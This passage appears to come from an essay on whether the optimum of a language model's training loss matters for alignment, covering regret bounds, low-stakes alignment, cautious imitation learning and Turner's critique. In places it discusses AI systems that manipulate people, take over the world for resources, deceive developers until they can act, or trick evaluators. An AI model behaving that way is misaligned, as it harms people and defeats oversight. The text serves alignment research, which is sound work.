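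Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, made this point with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player who picks moves at random still wins a third of the games. We therefore learn nothing interesting about that player from the fact that perfect play is extremely hard.

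In his first comment on the post, Christiano also asked how a model does its most useful thinking. It might reason about the world to predict what a person would write, or it might reason well because it has learned to copy the steps that people write down. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story turns out with its prediction of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second is more accurate in some respects, part of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning. A perfect predictor would have almost no use for such copying. But Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before it came near that limit, so the loss function alone could not determine which kind of reasoning a model would rely on.

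Another commenter doubted that these architectures could ever predict so well, given realistic limits on their size and training text, and thought the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky. The commenter added that even an implausibly good predictor might be harmless, because none of the sources in the training data would have written text that manipulated people and took over the world, so producing it would be a prediction error.

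This last argument appeals to outer alignment at the optimum. The person who replied objected that it assumes the system ends up doing what it was trained to do, and pointed out that a system could be dangerous long before it could reverse a hash. The appeal is especially weak for a limited model, which makes prediction errors all the time, such as inventing a birthday. A harmful text would also count as an error, but that does not show that the model will avoid it.

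According to one reviewer, the question of what a pure text predictor could do was "academic" by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data, reinforcement learning from human feedback and other kinds of training. That weakens any forecast, based on the prediction loss alone, that current systems will or won't surpass people.

### Few mistakes and low stakes

Learning theory links real learners to the optimum more rigorously. A regret bound limits how much worse a learner does, in total, than some ideal predictor. If that total is small, the learner can make only a few serious mistakes.

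Bayesian prediction has a particularly simple bound. Suppose that a learner averages the predictions of many hypotheses and gives the true one an initial weight w. The probability that the learner assigns to any text is then at least w times the true probability. Taking logarithms gives

total excess loss ≤ log (1/w)

for a text of any length. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the total excess is at most 1,000 bits. Over a billion tokens, that is a millionth of a bit per token.

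The bound does not restrict how those 1,000 bits are distributed across predictions. They would allow 50 mistakes in which the learner gives a nearly certain token a probability of one in a million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake can do. Fifty bad film recommendations would do little harm, but a single mistaken instruction to open a dam could do a lot.

Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) makes this condition part of the problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. If developers also keep collecting data and retraining while the system is in use, they can correct mistakes before the harm adds up. They then mostly need a good objective, because continued training corrects behaviour that departs from it.

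This works only under three conditions, and the prediction stage of a language model meets none of them reliably. First, no single decision can have high stakes, but some do. Second, training must continue while the model is in use, but training on human text usually ends before then, and nobody records what a human would have written in place of each token the model writes. Third, the simple Bayesian bound requires the true distribution to be among the hypotheses. If the best available hypothesis has an excess loss of 0.01 bits per token, the bound grows by that amount with every token and reaches about 10 million bits after a billion tokens, enough to allow 500,000 of the one-in-a-million mistakes. For a model with limited capacity, the number of errors the bound allows therefore keeps growing with use.

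*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops the requirement of low stakes and lets the learner ask for help. The learner imitates a human demonstrator and keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what the demonstrator would do. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the learner takes the first action 60% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks for help 30% of the time.

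As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. If the demonstrator would almost never cause some disaster, the learner is unlikely to cause it either, even if nobody has described that disaster in advance. The learner requests help less often as it gathers data.

This is the strongest guarantee of the kind, and it shows that an imperfect imitator can be safe without being close to perfect on average. But the safety comes from the caution and the requests for help, which are not part of cross-entropy training. A language model that minimises cross-entropy does nearly the opposite when it is unsure, spreading its probability over continuations that might be right. The guarantee also requires that one of the imitator's hypotheses describe the demonstrator exactly, and it relies on a computation over all the hypotheses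 that is infeasible when the demonstrator is as complicated as a person.

### A bad optimum as a warning

Hubinger acknowledged that training would basically never reach the optimum in practice, but he had a more modest reason for caring about it. He was worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise it hard. If a loss function works well with today's models and its optimum is aligned, he argued, better models are less likely to run into trouble as they lower the loss further. Today's good behaviour may not last if the optimum is bad.

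He argued that a good optimum nearly rules out cases in which the link between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme values, and cases in which the link was never causal, but that a model short of the optimum could still learn a rough proxy for the objective or deceive its developers until it has a chance to act.

A bad optimum is a useful warning only if future training will go far enough for the harm to appear. Suppose the benefit of optimising to level x is x − x²/100. The benefit peaks at 25 when x = 50, then falls to zero at the optimum, x = 100. If feasible training stops at 40, the benefit is 24 and the bad optimum never matters. If training can reach 80, the benefit drops to 16. If we know only that the benefit is positive today and zero at the optimum, we can infer that it peaks somewhere, but not whether any real system will pass that peak.

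The warning is most useful when harmful behaviour improves the score gradually, so that each stronger model can show a little more of it. Shah gave the example of an AI trained to do the best possible science. The optimal system would take over the world to get more laboratories and computers, and weaker systems could already gain something by acquiring resources. The case is less clear for next-token prediction. The warning would be relevant if an optimal predictor's harmful behaviour depended on accurately predicting manipulative people, because a much weaker model could show the same behaviour. But no feasible model would ever show it if it depended on computations like reversing a hash.

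Knowing an objective's optimum helps us compare it with other objectives and suggests what to look for as models improve, but it doesn't show that a particular model is aligned. A good optimum removes one reason to expect trouble later, but a model can still go wrong in all the ways that come from limited capacity and finite data.

### Turner's case against judging a loss by its optimum

Alex Turner, who wrote *Four usages of loss in AI* under the name TurnTrout, thinks the question starts from a mistaken picture of what a loss function does. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticises a strategy in which developers write a loss function that very closely captures what they want, train an AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious difficulty that developers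 could avoid or an assumption they don't need.

Turner compares a loss function to a chisel. During training, the loss produces a series of changes to the network that shape how it will behave. The loss does not have to represent the goal that developers want the network to have, just as a chisel does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. This reward is a good step in the dog's training, even though nobody wants its optimum, a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible. Turner quotes a similar view from Ngo, who thinks that people should worry less about the extreme optima of their objectives, because an objective matters through how samples from it shape a model's motivations.

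This fits the results of experiments on limited predictors. The order in which a network learns word frequencies, longer contexts and rare facts depends on the sequence of updates and on competition for capacity. Someone who knew only the optimum could not have predicted that a small network would repeatedly learn and forget a rare task. Turner says his critique does not apply equally to every way of dividing alignment into outer and inner parts.

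Some of his arguments apply only weakly to plain text prediction. He worries that an AI that cares about its evaluations will look for ways to trick the evaluator. When a model trains on a fixed corpus, the loss compares each prediction with a token that somebody has already written, so the model has no evaluator to trick. The worry applies more directly to later stages of training, when people or other models grade the answers.

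According to Turner, Shah treats the two views as different levels of accuracy. He says the idea that training simply optimises a network for low loss is like Newtonian mechanics, while the study of individual updates is like quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. On this view, people can reason from the optimum as long as they remember where the approximation fails. Physicists know fairly well when Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough, but nobody has a comparable rule for neural networks.

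Studying updates does not yet provide guarantees either. Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes a conversation with someone who hoped to shape a model's goals roughly, for instance by making it more cooperative or less willing to take risks. Demski answered that the central problem is the lack of any formal connection between the objective developers train on and the objective a model learns. Without one, he saw little basis for guarantees about even a rough result. Turner's approach also needs such a connection, namely a theory that predicts from a series of updates how a network will act in new situations. Wurgaft and colleagues came close to such a theory for transformers that predict draws from an urn, where they could write down both candidate algorithms in advance.
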